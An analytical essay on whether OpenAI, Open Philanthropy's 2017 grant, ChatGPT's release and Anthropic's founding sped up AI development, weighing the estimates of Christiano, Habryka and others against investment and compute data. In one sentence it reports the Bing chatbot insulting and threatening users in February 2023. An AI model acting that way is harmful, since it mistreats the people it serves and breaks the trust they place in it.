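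Comparing models by size exaggerates how quickly some developers caught up. Huawei's team trained PanGu-α on so little text that training took less than a fifth of GPT-3's compute. The table makes DeepMind look slower than it was, because DeepMind finished training Gopher a year before announcing it.

Huawei, Naver and AI21 were clearly responding to OpenAI. Huawei's paper cites GPT-3 as the example of what large language models can do, Naver's researchers called HyperCLOVA a Korean variant of GPT-3, and AI21 compared its model with GPT-3 and sold access to it much as OpenAI did. Their speed, like that of GPT-4's later rivals, mainly shows how easy OpenAI's models were to imitate. Karpathy had warned Musk of this in 2018, writing that if OpenAI published its research but could not compete with Google, it might be helping Google "for free".

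Microsoft and Nvidia had a more independent start. In October 2019 a Microsoft team published a method for spreading a model over many chips, designed for models with a trillion parameters, so somebody at Microsoft evidently expected much larger models by then. The strongest case for Google's independence is LaMDA, a conversational model announced in May 2021. Its largest version had 137 billion parameters, a little fewer than GPT-3, and it developed from the chatbot Meena, which predated GPT-3. The GPT-3 paper may have influenced LaMDA's size, but the project did not depend on the paper.

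The sizes of these earlier models allow a rough estimate of the delay. The largest conventional language model outside OpenAI grew from 340 million parameters in October 2018, with Google's BERT, to 17 billion in February 2020, a 50-fold rise in 16 months. If growth had then slowed to tenfold a year, other companies would have reached GPT-3's size around February 2021. If it had slowed to threefold, they would have done so in the spring of 2022. The delay would therefore have been between nine months and two years. Cottier's estimate of 11 months for GPT-3 alone falls within this range.

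But without OpenAI there would have been no GPT-1 or GPT-2 either, and both influenced other labs' models. Nvidia's model was an enlarged version of GPT-2, and one version of BERT was made the same size as GPT-1 so that the two could be compared. The trend that this estimate extends therefore already reflects OpenAI's work, and would probably have been slower without it.

Scaling might also have produced different kinds of language model. Google trained BERT to fill in missing words using the text on both sides of the gap. This made it good at interpreting search queries, which Google soon used it for, but bad at writing. Google's commercial interests favoured such systems. Without OpenAI, the largest language models of 2020 might have been used to rank search results and translate web pages, with chatbots as a smaller project.

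Without OpenAI, though, Google would probably have kept Sutskever, and perhaps Amodei, who was at Google Brain before he joined OpenAI in 2016. People who came to believe in scaling would then have been working at the company with the most chips. They would have had to persuade managers to let them use those chips on a text predictor with no planned product, but Google had approved AlphaGo Zero, which had no planned product either.

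Without OpenAI, a general-purpose model like GPT-3 would probably have appeared one to three years later. A delay of about one year is more plausible if the believers in scaling at Google would have won their argument early, and about three years if everyone would have waited for prices to fall.

### Did OpenAI bring general AI closer, or only language models?

Paul Christiano worked on the safety of language models at OpenAI until early 2021 and then founded his own research organisation. In 2022 he wrote that OpenAI had made AI arrive meaningfully sooner, that this was a significant downside, and that the organisation had not considered it adequately, although plenty of people concerned about safety had objected at the time. But he also thought that critics in the online community around Yudkowsky greatly overestimated the harm.

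Christiano's view rested partly on the idea of overhang. People at OpenAI had argued in its early years that slow progress was dangerous because the catch-up afterwards could be too sudden for society to adjust. For example, if the most expensive language model in 2023 had cost $1 million, a newly convinced company could have spent a hundred times as much on the next one. Because OpenAI started early, the industry made some of this increase in smaller steps.

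Christiano thought in hindsight that this effect had been real. He guessed that it had done more good than all the extra safety research people would have done if AI progress had been slower five years earlier, when very few people worked on safety. When a reader asked whether this meant that speeding up AI had been good, he said no. Slower progress would also have given the field of AI safety more time to grow, and he thought the loss of that time and other downsides outweighed the benefit. He suspected that people at OpenAI had found the overhang argument convincing partly because it suited them.

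Christiano also guessed that bringing AI forward by a year reduced humanity's chance of survival by less than one percentage point. That could still be an enormous loss, since one percent of the world's population is about 80 million people. He gave no calculation, and someone who thinks that alignment research is progressing quickly, or that AI is very likely to kill everyone without it, would put the figure much higher. He had also helped to invent the method of training on human judgements, so he was assessing an organisation whose results were partly his own.

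By 2022 Christiano no longer thought the old arguments could justify OpenAI's behaviour. He wrote that if OpenAI cared mainly about the long-term future, it should not be disclosing or deploying better systems, and probably should not be developing them.

Other people concerned about safety have debated whether a delay to language models would have given them more useful time. One of them argued that before anyone understood language models, most alignment research was heading for a dead end. Researchers had pictured an AI that pursued a fixed goal as literally as a computer program, and language models turned out to be quite different. On this view, the useful time is between the first capable language models and general AI.

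Whether OpenAI shortened the interval between language models and general AI depends on how much it moved each date. Suppose it brought language models forward by two years. If general AI also comes two years earlier, the interval stays the same length. If the date of general AI doesn't change, researchers gain two years. If overhang would have let a late-starting field make up half of the lost time, general AI comes only one year earlier, and researchers gain one year.

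Another participant guessed that the time between language models and general AI is more or less fixed, because language models are impressive and useful enough to attract the money and talent that lead to general AI. If that is right, OpenAI brought both forward and gave researchers no extra time between them.

Investment growth since 2022 gives this guess some support, because much of the money came in response to language models. The claim that earlier research was nearly worthless is harder to accept. Training on human judgements, for example, dates from 2017, when researchers tried it on simulated robots and Atari games. A delay of one to three years before 2020 would therefore have had some value, though probably less than an equally long delay today, when far more people would use it.

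### Would OpenAI have run out of money without Open Philanthropy?

Critics have also blamed Open Philanthropy for speeding up AI. In March 2017 the foundation, which makes large grants to reduce the risks of advanced AI, announced that it would give OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. In return its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board.

Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, especially from a say in OpenAI's approach to safety, rather than from the money. OpenAI had asked only about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the larger arrangement. It was comfortable with the size of its contribution because OpenAI had other significant sources of income. It also disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, advised the foundation and shared a house with Karnofsky,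 who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, the blogger Benjamin Hoffman (2017) argued that if OpenAI did not need the money, it must be getting something else, namely an endorsement from Open Philanthropy, a foundation known for its concern about AI risk. By his count, the grant was larger than all of the foundation's other AI safety grants combined.

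Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant of $30 million was much more important to OpenAI's finances than either party could have known. It was only 3 percent of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had promised, but most of that billion never arrived. If donors gave the non-profit about $130 million in total, as OpenAI's later figures suggest, Open Philanthropy supplied nearly a quarter of it.

The grant still cannot have been necessary for OpenAI's existence, because OpenAI was more than a year old when it received the money. The more serious objection is that the grant helped OpenAI survive until it had something impressive to show investors. One critic compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 percent chance of producing a breakthrough. A laboratory with $100 million would have a 63 percent chance of at least one breakthrough (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰),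 and one with $130 million would have a 73 percent chance. With these invented numbers, the $30 million grant would have raised OpenAI's chance of success by about 10 percentage points.

Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, rejected the comparison. He had watched several funding rounds as a board member of Vicarious, an AI company that tried to imitate the brain, and said that investors had needed only an exciting story and some smaller milestones. But Vicarious kept raising money for years without achieving much, so his example shows that OpenAI could probably have survived without the grant, but not that it would have made the same progress.

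The dates support Moskovitz's conclusion better than his example does. OpenAI spent roughly $30 million in 2017, so the grant would have covered about a year at that rate, and less as OpenAI grew. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two more years, even with aggressive growth. Microsoft invested seven months later. Without the grant, OpenAI would have had a smaller reserve, but its money would probably still have lasted until Microsoft invested.

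Without the grant, OpenAI might also have turned to investors sooner. A commenter who had reviewed Open Philanthropy's correspondence from 2016 and discussed it with Karnofsky thought this was the most likely alternative, with OpenAI creating its for-profit company before 2019. If so, the grant may have slightly slowed OpenAI's move into business. Some evidence suggests that Open Philanthropy's money encouraged OpenAI to remain a non-profit. In September 2017 Shivon Zilis, who kept Musk informed about OpenAI, told him that the plan for a for-profit company had irritated Karnofsky, who might offer a larger sum if OpenAI remained a non-profit. Altman had mentioned $100 million, but Karnofsky had made no firm commitment.

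The endorsement that Hoffman described could have mattered more than the cash. Many people who worried about AI went to work at OpenAI, and some, including Amodei, were central to scaling up its models. One safety researcher has guessed that staff with such worries brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, and that the grant money had a tiny effect by comparison. But the researcher did not think most of them were there because of the grant. Amodei joined in 2016, before Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI anything.

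## Did the release of ChatGPT start the race, or only set its date?

ChatGPT was not the best chatbot that OpenAI could have offered in November 2022. The company had finished training GPT-4 that August, and Altman demonstrated it at Bill Gates's house on the 24th, according to a trial exhibit that *Highlights musk v altman openai* quotes. OpenAI planned to release GPT-4 early in 2023, along with a few chatbots that would let people try it. But in mid-November executives changed their minds and told staff to release a chatbot based on an older model, GPT-3.5, in two weeks. Kevin Roose of the New York Times pieced this together from interviews with employees, in a column that Picciano (2023) reprinted in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!*

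The abandoned plan is a good baseline because history would have to change in only one way: the executives would have to stick to it. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have caused the same excitement on that date, releasing ChatGPT early started the race about 15 weeks sooner. The gap would be longer if the public had paid less attention to GPT-4, and shorter if a rival had released something popular first.

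### Why OpenAI did not wait

ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a December 2021 project that searched the internet and wrote answers, according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024). Researchers gave GPT-3.5 a similar conversational interface, but they had little reason to expect a hit. OpenAI had shown a chatbot at a Microsoft conference earlier in 2022 and attracted almost no interest. About 50 friends and relatives tried the new prototype, and only about a tenth used it every day. The team considered turning it into a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding. Brockman told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by it," and Forbes reported that OpenAI nearly didn't release it (Willison, 2025).

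Some staff wanted to wait for GPT-4, or at least for a more polished product. Meta had just withdrawn Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it made up research. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Altman both thought it important to get AI into people's hands quickly, and Schulman made the final decision. OpenAI said in its announcement that it wanted users' feedback. Another reason, according to Roose's sources, was that some executives feared a rival would release a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready.

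The Atlantic later reported that the rival OpenAI had in mind was Anthropic. Anthropic had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022, but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly to avoid speeding up AI. If the report is right, holding Claude back did not slow OpenAI down, because a rumour about Claude was enough to make it hurry. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader also takes fewer precautions when it knows a rival is close. The Verge reports that nobody had tested ChatGPT for security weaknesses when OpenAI's two-week sprint began.

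In an internal poll, most employees guessed that ChatGPT would attract 10,000 to 50,000 users. When somebody suggested a million, colleagues called it wildly optimistic. Brockman predicted "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes", according to a press account quoted in New Savanna (2023). Business Insider reported that the team expected the real excitement to come with GPT-4. ChatGPT passed a million users in five days. Two months later it had more than 30 million according to Roose's sources, although GeekWire gives the more familiar figure of 100 million.

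OpenAI's board did not take part in the decision to release ChatGPT. Two directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified that they learned of the release from screenshots on Twitter. In his defence, Altman said that ChatGPT was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months. Shivon Zilis, another director, said that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*.

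OpenAI expected ChatGPT to attract 50,000 users, so it had little reason to consider how competitors would react. It was more careful with GPT-4. Before the release, it asked expert forecasters how different launch plans would affect the speed of the AI race, and they predicted that a further six-month delay and quieter publicity would both slow it. OpenAI released GPT-4 without that delay. It also acknowledged, after its recent experience, that a quietly publicized launch can still attract wide attention.

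### What rivals had not released

Google had had a conversational model, LaMDA, since 2021. "LaMDA was genuinely ChatGPT before ChatGPT," Suleyman said in ITPro's *LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT*. He recalled that about half the people at Google thought it was the future of search, while the other half thought it would never be safe, would always make things up and would damage the search business. Suleyman left Google early in 2022, so by his account some insiders wanted to ship LaMDA well before ChatGPT came out. He later founded a chatbot company and then ran AI at Microsoft, and both jobs give him reason to portray Google as timid.

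Google's statements from before ChatGPT's release are better evidence than later accounts, because they could not have been shaped to explain why Google fell behind. Four weeks before the release, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, was asked about making such technology public. O'Brien (2023), in *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*, quotes him as saying that Google should not let people "produce stuff en masse without any controls" at that stage. He did not think it would be responsible for Google to lead the way.

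After the release, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told employees that the company had much more "reputational risk" than a start-up, according to Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. He also admitted that chatbots met "a need that people seem to have", as 9to5Google (2022) reported. Google also had a financial reason for caution. It earns money when people click on ads beside search results, and TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* pointed out that ads are hard to fit into a conversation.

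All this makes it hard to take literally Pichai's later claim that Google was probably a few months from launching. LaMDA had been working for at least 18 months, and the main obstacles were errors, reputation and advertising, none of which was going away soon. According to The Hans India's *Sundar Pichai Admits Google Was Ready for ChatGPT but Moved Too Cautiously*, Pichai has also said that he "knew the window had shifted" when ChatGPT launched. In other words, ChatGPT had shown that the public would tolerate a chatbot that made mistakes, and Google may have needed another company to show this first.

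Blake Lemoine, an engineer Google had fired after he publicly claimed that LaMDA was sentient, told TheWrap that Google would release LaMDA if ChatGPT became a real threat, and that LaMDA "would smoke ChatGPT". Google did release a version of LaMDA in its chatbot Bard, which it announced in February 2023. But the advertisement for Bard contained a factual error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value. Google replaced LaMDA with a stronger model within a few months. Its technology was therefore probably further behind than Suleyman and Lemoine believed.

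Several other chatbots existed by then:

- Two of the researchers behind LaMDA had left Google in 2021, frustrated that it would not release their work. Their company, Character.AI, opened a chatbot to the public in September 2022, mainly for conversations with fictional characters.
- DeepMind described a chatbot called Sparrow the same month. Hassabis told Time magazine that DeepMind was considering a limited release in 2023.
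- Meta had released BlenderBot in August 2022, but few people liked it.

With so many companies working on chatbots, a popular one would almost certainly have appeared before long, even without ChatGPT. But two of these chatbots were already public before ChatGPT and had not started a race, so releasing a chatbot was not enough by itself. ChatGPT was free, easy to use and good at a wide range of tasks.

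### A forecast from May 2022

Gwern's forecast in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), made six months before ChatGPT, provides a baseline. Gwern expected that over the next two years the largest companies would be "too terrified of PR" to give users direct access to powerful models. They would use the models out of sight, for example to rank search results, while start-ups built the striking applications.

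Until ChatGPT's release in November, the forecast fitted Google well and Meta less well, since Meta released two models and withdrew one. Within four months of ChatGPT's release, Microsoft and Google had released chatbots to the public. Gwern later called the forecast "the most important wrong prediction" in the essay, and compared ChatGPT to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 alarmed the United States into a space race.

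The failed forecast supports the view that ChatGPT changed how large companies behaved. But Gwern was only one forecaster, and the forecast was also wrong about what would have happened if OpenAI had kept to its plan, because Gwern did not know that GPT-4 and its chatbots were due in early 2023. In the later note, Gwern suggested that without ChatGPT the same shock might not have come until GPT-4, released 15 weeks after ChatGPT, or until people encountered the personality of Claude 3, released 15 months after ChatGPT.

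GPT-4 seems the more likely trigger. It was much more capable than GPT-3.5, and OpenAI already intended to let the public talk to it. Cost is the main reason to expect a longer delay. At release, GPT-4 was so expensive to run that OpenAI charged ChatGPT users $20 a month for it. Developers had been paying to use models similar to GPT-3.5 since early 2022 without causing a sensation, so free access may have been essential. A race would probably still have begun in 2023, but perhaps in the summer or autumn rather than March.

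### Google changed course, but Microsoft had already chosen

Google's reaction is the clearest effect of ChatGPT. The company declared a "code red" and moved staff onto AI. It also told one team to prioritize "working on a response to ChatGPT", according to a memo that O'Brien cites. In April 2023 Pichai merged Google Brain and DeepMind, which had competed for years, and put Hassabis in charge. DeepMind had been negotiating for more independence from Google as recently as 2021. The merged laboratory's main task was to build Gemini, a rival to OpenAI's models.

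Gwern says that this ended DeepMind's research on Gato, a single network that could play games, describe images and control a robot arm. Hassabis has also expressed regret about the change. He told the Guardian in 2025 that if the choice had been his, he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer and done more work like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and perhaps cured cancer. But he could not have made that choice for OpenAI, and DeepMind's plans for Sparrow suggest he would not have kept chatbots from the public for very long.

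Microsoft announced its $10 billion investment in OpenAI in January 2023, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, was already preparing it in April 2022, so it was mostly not a response to ChatGPT's release. That April, he wrote in an email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, GeekWire reported from the trial. IBM had let Microsoft supply the software for its personal computers, and Microsoft became the more powerful company. Negotiations with OpenAI began in the summer of 2022. Altman told employees that OpenAI needed to reach $100 million in revenue to justify the investment.

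According to Olson's *Supremacy*, Nadella had been convinced by GitHub Copilot, a tool that used an OpenAI model to suggest computer code. OpenAI also showed Microsoft GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, and Microsoft used it for the chatbot it added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Nadella told an interviewer at the time that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google dance.

Google would very likely have faced an AI-powered Bing in 2023 even without ChatGPT, because Microsoft already had the money, the model and a motive to attack Google's search business. ChatGPT probably led Microsoft to release the Bing chatbot sooner, and certainly drew more attention to it. It also led Nadella to press for revenue. In January 2023 he texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT, and Altman later replied that it had six million daily users and had turned away 50 million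 people who had tried to sign up.

### Was the effect a week or several months?

*Briefly how I've updated since ChatGPT* argues that rivals would have rushed to catch up whenever somebody released an equivalent AI. That does not settle how much difference an earlier start made. The most detailed attempt to answer that question is in the early 2023 comments on Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains models on people's judgements. Christiano helped to invent it, and OpenAI used it for ChatGPT.

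Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He thought these effects were equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI research. Christiano found the figure unreasonable. In his view, ChatGPT had such an impact because people had underestimated language models, and they would soon have realized this anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He suggested asking how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

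Christiano also objected that if Habryka gave every important event this much credit, the effects would add up to far more than the total variation in AI investment. He later withdrew part of this objection, because the variances of independent events add up, and a variance is the square of a typical effect. Suppose investment typically varies by $100 billion. A hundred independent events could each move it up or down by $10 billion, since √(100 × 10²) = 100, and each would explain only 1 percent of the variance.

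Habryka resolved part of the dispute by explaining what he was counting. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including spending inside companies such as Google. He guessed that the total could vary by half from year to year, and that half of this variation depended on which products succeeded. By that estimate, $50 billion to $125 billion depended on products, and ChatGPT's $10 billion was 8 to 20 percent of it. Christiano was willing to accept a $10 billion increase on such a large total, which amounts to 2 to 5 percent.

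He guessed that this would make general AI arrive one to two weeks sooner, or less than a week sooner if the increase lasted only a year. Allowing for other effects, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed general AI by one to four weeks. Habryka's final estimate in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* was eight to 16 weeks. He thought each extra dollar would speed up general AI three to five times as much as an average dollar of AI investment, because more of the money would go to companies trying to build it. He also allowed for some chance that ChatGPT had made the race much more intense, and expected the first $10 billion to attract more investment.

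A simple formula produces similar numbers, though neither of them gave one. Suppose AI investment doubles every year and progress keeps pace with it. Permanently raising investment by a fraction x then shifts the whole curve earlier by log₂(1 + x) years. For a 5 percent increase, this is 0.07 years, or 3.7 weeks.

| Assumption about the extra $10 billion | Effective increase | General AI arrives earlier by |
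| --- | --- | --- |
| Total investment is $500 billion | 2% | 1.5 weeks |
| Total investment is $200 billion | 5% | 3.7 weeks |
| Total is $500 billion, and each extra dollar counts four times | 8% | 5.8 weeks |
| Total is $200 billion, and each extra dollar counts four times | 20% | 13.7 weeks |
| Total is $50 billion | 20% | 13.7 weeks |

Most of the gap between the two men's estimates therefore comes from how much more each extra dollar counts, and Habryka said he was hugely uncertain about that number. The total invested matters just as much. Another participant thought $50 billion was closer to what the major companies would spend between them, because $50 billion each would mean hiring about 55,000 people per company. That figure leaves out start-ups, which Habryka put at about $100 billion. The formula also supports Christiano's estimate less if investment grows more slowly, since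 a 5 percent increase is worth 6.3 weeks when growth is 50 percent a year.

If GPT-4 would have started the same boom, ChatGPT started it 15 weeks earlier. Christiano's figures imply that general AI would arrive earlier by between 7 and 27 percent of those 15 weeks, and Habryka's imply roughly half or all of them.

How much ChatGPT sped up later AI development depends on what investors respond to. If they respond to the best AI they can see, GPT-4 would have brought investment to about the same level in March 2023 with or without ChatGPT. If a boom needs time for companies to raise money, hire people and order chips, starting 15 weeks earlier makes everything happen about 15 weeks earlier. Both probably matter. In the months between the two releases, most research was still done by laboratories that already had plenty of money and would have worked almost as fast without ChatGPT. ChatGPT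 therefore seems more likely to have sped up development by a few weeks than by several months, unless GPT-4 would have failed to excite the public.

The participants also disagreed about whether rivals could have copied ChatGPT without RLHF. Habryka attributed at least half of its impact to the method and said that no other lab focused on capabilities had a working version except Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. Christiano thought that training on examples of good conversations would have worked nearly as well. When the Bing chatbot began insulting and threatening users in February 2023, Habryka took it as evidence against Christiano, though this relied on Gwern's guess that Microsoft had built it without RLHF. Habryka did not mention that DeepMind had also used RLHF for Sparrow. Like Anthropic's version, though, Sparrow was not independent of OpenAI, because Geoffrey Irving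 worked on it after leading similar work there.

### Did the trends change in 2022 and 2023?

The compute used to train the largest AI models grew at about the same rate before and after the release of ChatGPT. If ChatGPT had greatly increased the pace of AI, that growth might have sped up after 2022. The research group Epoch AI found that this compute grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to May 2024. By its estimates, GPT-4, which OpenAI trained before it released ChatGPT, used nearly 70 times as much as GPT-3, or about 4.5-fold growth a year between their releases. Grok 3, which Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, used roughly 20 times as much as GPT-4, or nearly fivefold growth a year.

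This rules out a dramatic acceleration in compute but cannot settle the dispute between Habryka and Christiano. At a growth rate of 4.5-fold a year, moving the trend forward by 15 weeks would increase the compute of the largest model at any given date by only about 54 percent, and moving it forward by four weeks would increase it by 12 percent. Individual models often differ from the trend by more than that, and the uncertainty in Epoch's estimates for many of them is also larger.

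The trend might also have slowed without ChatGPT. Epoch estimates that the cost of the largest training runs has more than doubled every year since 2016, and that GPT-4's run cost about $40 million. Microsoft's $10 billion could have paid for a few more years of growth at that rate even without a boom. Runs that cost billions are much harder to justify without chatbot revenue, so the boom probably matters more for the models of 2026 than for those of 2024.

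Private investment in generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) did jump, from about $3 billion in 2022 to $25 billion in 2023, according to Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics. If the second figure includes Microsoft's $10 billion, which was already being arranged before ChatGPT's release, the remaining increase is about $12 billion, close to Habryka's guess. Private investment in AI of all kinds fell slightly, from $103 billion to $96 billion, as higher interest rates hurt start-ups, so at first the boom mostly moved money from other kinds of AI to generative AI.

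Nvidia's quarterly revenue from data centres, most of it from AI chips, rose from $3.6 billion to $18.4 billion in the year to January 2024. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $150 billion on buildings and equipment in each of 2022 and 2023, then about $230 billion in 2024. If ChatGPT caused the whole boom, Habryka's $10 billion looks far too low for these later years. But if GPT-4 would have set off the same boom a few months later, ChatGPT accounts only for the difference those months made. Annual figures can't separate the effects of the two releases, which were 15 weeks apart.

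Experts also changed their forecasts. AI Impacts has repeatedly asked AI researchers when machines will have a 50 percent chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer barely changed between the 2016 survey (2061) and the summer of 2022 (2060), but by October 2023 it had moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

ChatGPT was only partly responsible for that as well. Specialists learned little from it about what AI could do, because they could already use similar models. GPT-4, by contrast, was a real advance. People who followed the field closely had changed their minds before ChatGPT came out. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the predicted date for a weak form of general AI became roughly a decade earlier in the spring of 2022, after the announcements of Google's PaLM, OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and DeepMind's Gato.

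### Chatbots, secrecy and politics

ChatGPT made the chatbot "the primary way the world interacts with large language models", according to *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*. Before it, companies had mostly put language models inside other products, such as search engines and Copilot. OpenAI's plans for GPT-4 included chatbots, so the format would probably have caught on without ChatGPT. But Google would have had more time to develop its own approach, and DeepMind might have continued with Gato.

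ChatGPT also made companies less willing to wait. AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety* says ChatGPT "probably pushed others to deployment". Sarah Myers West, the institute's managing director, worries that companies are releasing products before anyone fully understands how they behave. Google released Bard less than five months after Ghahramani had said that doing something similar would be irresponsible. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and what the public could already use had narrowed.

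Google became more secretive as well. In February 2023 Dean told researchers they could share their work only after the company had turned it into products, according to the Washington Post. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training data the next month, citing competition and safety, but it had been growing less open since 2019, when it delayed the full release of GPT-2. Meta, by contrast, let outside researchers download its LLaMA models. ChatGPT therefore probably made Google publish less, but it did not affect every company the same way.

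ChatGPT also interested people who would otherwise have ignored AI. A commenter on Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* called it a compelling proof of concept for investing heavily in AI, and mentioned a Peking University professor who was urging China to do everything it could to beat the United States to AGI. Baidu was preparing its own chatbot by early 2023, but it had been developing language models since 2019, so ChatGPT gave it a product to imitate more than a reason to enter the field.

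Governments also began to pay attention. Altman met lawmakers in Washington in January 2023 and testified to the Senate in May, and Britain held an international summit on AI safety that November. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023. Some of the political work began before ChatGPT. The European Union's governments had negotiated for months before they agreed on rules for general-purpose AI, six days after ChatGPT's release.

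Habryka feared that regulation would be much harder with both Microsoft and Google committed to the race. Another participant replied that large companies often support rules they can afford to follow but smaller competitors cannot, and that alarming products make the public more willing to accept regulation. Earlier public concern might then offset some of the harm from a faster race, provided that governments use the time it gives them.

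The best-known call for a slowdown in 2023 was an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It was published eight days after GPT-4 was released. Without ChatGPT, the letter could still have cited GPT-4, but far fewer of its readers would ever have used a chatbot.

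## Did the founding of Anthropic speed up the race or make it safer?

At the end of 2020 several people who had built GPT-3 resigned from OpenAI, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic, led by Dario and Daniela Amodei. According to a 2025 book by the journalist Karen Hao, they thought Altman had settled the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3 in advance, while letting people who disagreed believe they still had a say. Hao writes that the quarrel was also about power, because Dario Amodei wanted to develop AI according to his own values. The group left in a hurry because scaling laws implied that frontier models would keep getting more expensive, so anyone who waited might never raise enough money to compete.

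Their case for starting a rival has four premises:

- Powerful AI is coming whether or not they build it.
- Some safety research works only on models near the frontier, so safety researchers need to have such models.
- The danger depends on who builds AI and how, so it is better to have careful developers at the frontier.
- If a careful company succeeds, its rivals will copy its precautions. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top".

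In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei restated the third premise and rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

Anthropic sounds replaceable in the first premise and irreplaceable in the third, but both premises can be true if the first is about the pace of AI development and the third is about its direction. In that case, founding Anthropic should have sped up AI very little but changed how companies build it.

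### Where else the founders might have gone

If the founders had stayed at OpenAI, keeping the people who led GPT-3 would have sped the company up, but having one competitor fewer would have slowed it down, so the pace might have been much the same. Whether OpenAI would have been safer depends on how much influence the founders would have had. They had already lost the arguments over Microsoft and GPT-3. Jan Leike, who co-led a later OpenAI team on controlling AI smarter than people, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had come second to products, and joined Anthropic.

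The founders might not have tried to slow OpenAI's research either. Hao reports that Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, although some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. He argued that OpenAI should build larger models as fast as it could but not release them immediately.

Anthropic's founders could also have gone to Google, where Amodei had worked before OpenAI. After GPT-3, Jeff Dean urged Google's research groups to pool their chips and train one giant model. Hao says Google's leaders did not agree until ChatGPT alarmed them. People who had just built GPT-3 might have persuaded them sooner. If the founders would otherwise have joined Google, starting Anthropic may even have slowed progress at the frontier in 2021 and 2022, because they went to a company with far fewer chips.

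Founding Anthropic looks most harmful if the founders would otherwise have left frontier work, because the field would then have had one fewer competitor and lost some of its best researchers. This was the least likely of the three alternatives, since the founders believed in scaling and had investors willing to fund it. It therefore deserves little weight in estimating what would have happened without Anthropic, but it is very relevant to whether the founders did the right thing, because they were free to choose it.

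If Anthropic had not been founded, its investors would have spent their money on something else. Anthropic's defenders argue that venture capitalists would have backed start-ups with less interest in safety, and that Google would have spent more on its own AI. Another group might also have left OpenAI later to start a rival with safety as its stated purpose. Ilya Sutskever left in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which suggests that such a rival might have appeared about three years later than Anthropic did.

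The racing model of Armstrong and colleagues gives a reason to worry about any additional laboratory. With μ = 2, e = 1 and no team knowing any team's capability, including its own, going from two teams to three raises the chance of a disaster from zero to 33 percent. But the model cannot test the founders' claim that Anthropic would take more precautions than its rivals would in the same position, because all the teams in the model have the same values.

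### Did Anthropic bring AI forward by months?

In a long history of Anthropic written in 2025, a critic called the founders "moderate accelerationists". The critic guessed that OpenAI had brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and gave Amodei's circle much of the responsibility because they had scaled up GPT-2 and GPT-3 and published the scaling laws. They did that work before Anthropic existed, so it is relevant to how much to trust the founders but cannot be an effect of founding the company.

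In mid-2023, another critic guessed that Anthropic's existence had, over about nine months, led to two significant new product features and brought advanced AI forward by three to five months. Google hardly competed for most of that time, so Anthropic was the only company putting pressure on OpenAI. Without it, OpenAI could have waited longer to release ChatGPT and GPT-4, and would have felt less need to connect GPT-4 to other software. Anthropic had also just released a version of its chatbot Claude that could read about 75,000 words at once. OpenAI offered a higher limit six months later.

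Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei, replied that releasing a product some months early does not bring advanced AI forward by the same number of months. The critic thought it would bring advanced AI forward by even more, because an early release attracts money, talent and demand for chips, which then speed up everything else. Karnofsky answered that those things would have come anyway, so moving them all three months earlier could not bring advanced AI forward by more than three months. He is right unless an early release permanently raises the rate of progress.

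He also pointed out that policymakers would have paid attention later if ChatGPT had come later. But he did not dismiss the critic's worry. In mid-2022 he had feared that a new frontier lab would speed up AI in this way, and he thought such a lab would do less additional harm once ChatGPT was out.

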